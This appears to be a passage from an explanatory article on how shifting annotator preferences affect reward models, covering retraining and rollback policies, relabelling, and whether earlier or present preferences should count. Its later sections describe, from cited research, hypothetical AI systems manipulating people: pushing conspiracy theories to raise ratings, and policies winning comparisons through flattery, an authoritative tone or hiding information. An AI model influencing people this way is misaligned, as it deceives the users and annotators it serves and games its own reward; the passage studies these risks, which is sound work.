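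Discounting requires no detector and raises no alarm, so it adapts to recent labels whether or not they are reliable. Suppose the company's agreement rate fell because a quarter of its labels in the past four weeks were random. At a discount of 0.8 per week, those four weeks would make up 59% of the total weight, compared with 8% without a discount, and the company would lose much of the information in its good older labels.

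### Matching the response to the cause

Keswani and colleagues recommend reweighting for legitimate changes and noise-tolerant training methods for random changes, but their own data show that choosing between them can be hard. They had more than 400 people repeat six comparisons of kidney patients over three to five sessions, within about two weeks. On average, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. For the least consistent group, a personal model trained on one session usually predicted less well as the person made more choices. These people gave different features different importance from session to session, but Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether their views were developing or their answers were partly random.

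Retraining is also only one of the possible responses to an alarm. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, propose a framework that retrains a model only if it passes three checks:

- A detector has raised an alarm.
- Enough labels are available from after the estimated change, by default 70% of the planned training set.
- The current model's accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

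If there are signs of trouble but a check fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. A newly trained model first handles a fifth of the incoming data, then all of it. The old model stays available, and the system rolls back to it if the new one does clearly worse. After a rollback for poor performance, the system may retrain early in an emergency, but after a rollback for corrupted data, it must wait until the data are clean or a long waiting period has passed.

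In tests on 13 data streams, this framework did not perform as well as Sadeghian and colleagues had expected. They had predicted that it would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, and would do much better when labels were scarce, retraining was expensive or data were corrupted. When retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, frequent retraining worked best. When retraining was more expensive, the framework beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, each within a limited range of costs. Compared with a policy that retrained after every alarm, it retrained only an eighth to a third as often before any real change had occurred. On a stream of subtly corrupted data, it rolled back some models but still did worse than policies that kept retraining.

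None of the streams contained preference labels. It is also hard to weigh retraining against prediction errors, because retraining a reward model and then a policy is far more expensive than one wrong prediction, but an error in the reward model can affect every answer the policy produces. The distinction between causes is still useful, and the table applies it to the changes the company might find.

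| Cause | Old labels | New labels | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new policy writes closer or unfamiliar responses | Keep | Keep | Retrain on both |
| Careless annotators | Keep | Relabel or leave out | Restore the old reward model if the new one has already learned from them |
| A stressful month | Keep | Set aside | Alert someone, then repeat the anchors once conditions improve |
| A new guideline | Relabel where it matters | Keep | Split the data at the guideline's date and retrain |
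| Newcomers misread the guideline | Keep if the guideline has not changed their meaning | Relabel the newcomers' | Train the newcomers again |
| Annotators notice more errors | Relabel where it matters | Keep | Retrain |
| A lasting change in values | Keep a copy, then discount or relabel | Keep | Decide which standard should count |

The company may need to relabel only a small share of its old comparisons. In the earlier example in which length lost most of its weight, the favoured response changed in about 12% of comparisons. For 104,000 old labels, that is about 12,500, or six weeks of work. The company could find likely cases by fitting the feature model separately to each period and selecting the comparisons for which the two versions predict different favoured responses. It should also relabel a random sample of the rest to look for changes the models missed.

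Splitting the labels by period lets the company keep the old ones without treating them as if they followed the new standard. The company could fit a separate weight for length in each period and use all the labels to estimate a shared weight for accuracy. This uses more data than training two separate reward models, and it preserves the old standard in case the company wants to return to it. But the result depends on choosing the right features to separate by period.

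*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses a much finer split for people who score an artificial agent's behaviour in real time. Because their standards shift, it converts scores into preferences by comparing only those given within the same window of about five seconds. It discards differences smaller than 5% of the scoring range. Pairwise labels have less need of this correction, because a change in strictness affects both options and largely cancels out.

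If the company suspects that strain has affected its annotators, it should test any new reward model on labels from people who are not under that strain, because test labels from the same annotators would have the same bias.

### Which standard should count

Suppose the company's annotators used to prefer thorough answers but now, after a year of reading AI responses, prefer short ones, and the company has ruled out carelessness, stress and misunderstandings as causes. Collecting more labels would help the company measure both standards more precisely, but someone would still have to choose between them.

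*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the choice between a person's earlier and present preferences when the AI system serving that person can also influence them. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier wish or her present one.

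"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" uses a mathematical model in which a person's reward function can change. At each step, the system's action affects both the outside world and how the person will judge later actions. The paper compares eight possible objectives for the system and finds that every one either risks rewarding unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be practical.

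Current preferences belong to the people who will use the system now, which is the obvious reason to follow them. Annotators may also have learned something. Those in the EvalGen study changed their criteria after seeing outputs they had not imagined, and it would be odd to hold them to rules they wrote beforehand. Son and colleagues treat present preferences as the most important, but note that a finished model will serve future users according to past preferences.

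The main argument against this is that the system may have caused the change. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. If the system maximises Bob's ratings at the time he gives them, influencing him is the best strategy over any period of three steps or more.

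RLHF annotators are usually not the policy's users, but the policy can influence them too. Carroll and colleagues point out that a policy can learn to win comparisons through flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. If annotators come to expect such answers, training the policy to meet their latest standard would reward it for having changed that standard. This could happen, but the annotator studies described earlier do not show that it has.

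**The original standard.** Following the original preferences seems to solve this problem, because the system gains nothing from changing people's minds. It also suits a company that has promised to follow a fixed written policy. If the policy says that accuracy comes before brevity, annotators who now put brevity first have departed from it, even if their new preference is sincere.

But the original standard may have been worse. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in", and regular retraining may not fix it, because the chatbot's influence can lead him to express the same preferences again.

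The original standard doesn't always remove the incentive to influence people, either. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition has an incentive to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this changes his preferences and makes him unhappy.

The company may want to follow neither the old standard nor the new one, because both sets of labels record quick judgments that people might reject after more thought. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgments made during an interaction can mislead when the consequences come later. Someone may like a short answer today and discover next week that it left out a necessary warning. The company could ask users again after they have acted on the advice, but this would be slow and produce far fewer labels.

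Keswani and colleagues also raise the possibility that neither the earlier nor the later preference should count. Some people may not have settled views yet, so the company might do better to keep asking. But if it follows what people would want after proper reflection, someone has to decide what counts as proper reflection. Carroll and colleagues see the same problem with any objective that depends on choosing one reward function as correct.

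They also consider using the preferences people would have had without the AI system. The company could approximate these by recruiting people who have read few of its policy's responses. If these newcomers also prefer short answers, exposure to the policy is less likely to have caused the preference. But preferences that develop without AI are not necessarily better, and a tutor or a therapy chatbot is supposed to change how people think.

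Carroll and colleagues show that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if the story is changed but the mathematics stays exactly the same. We therefore can't always tell from the reward functions, let alone from preference labels, whether a change is manipulation or education.

Their most cautious proposal allows the system to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves only doing nothing. The company could use a milder form of the idea by training on the comparisons where the old and new standards favour the same response and sending the others to whoever is responsible for its written policy. If the standards conflict on 12% of comparisons, the company can use the other 88% without deciding which standard is right. But it would still have to decide about the conflicting ones, since its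 model has to write answers of some length.
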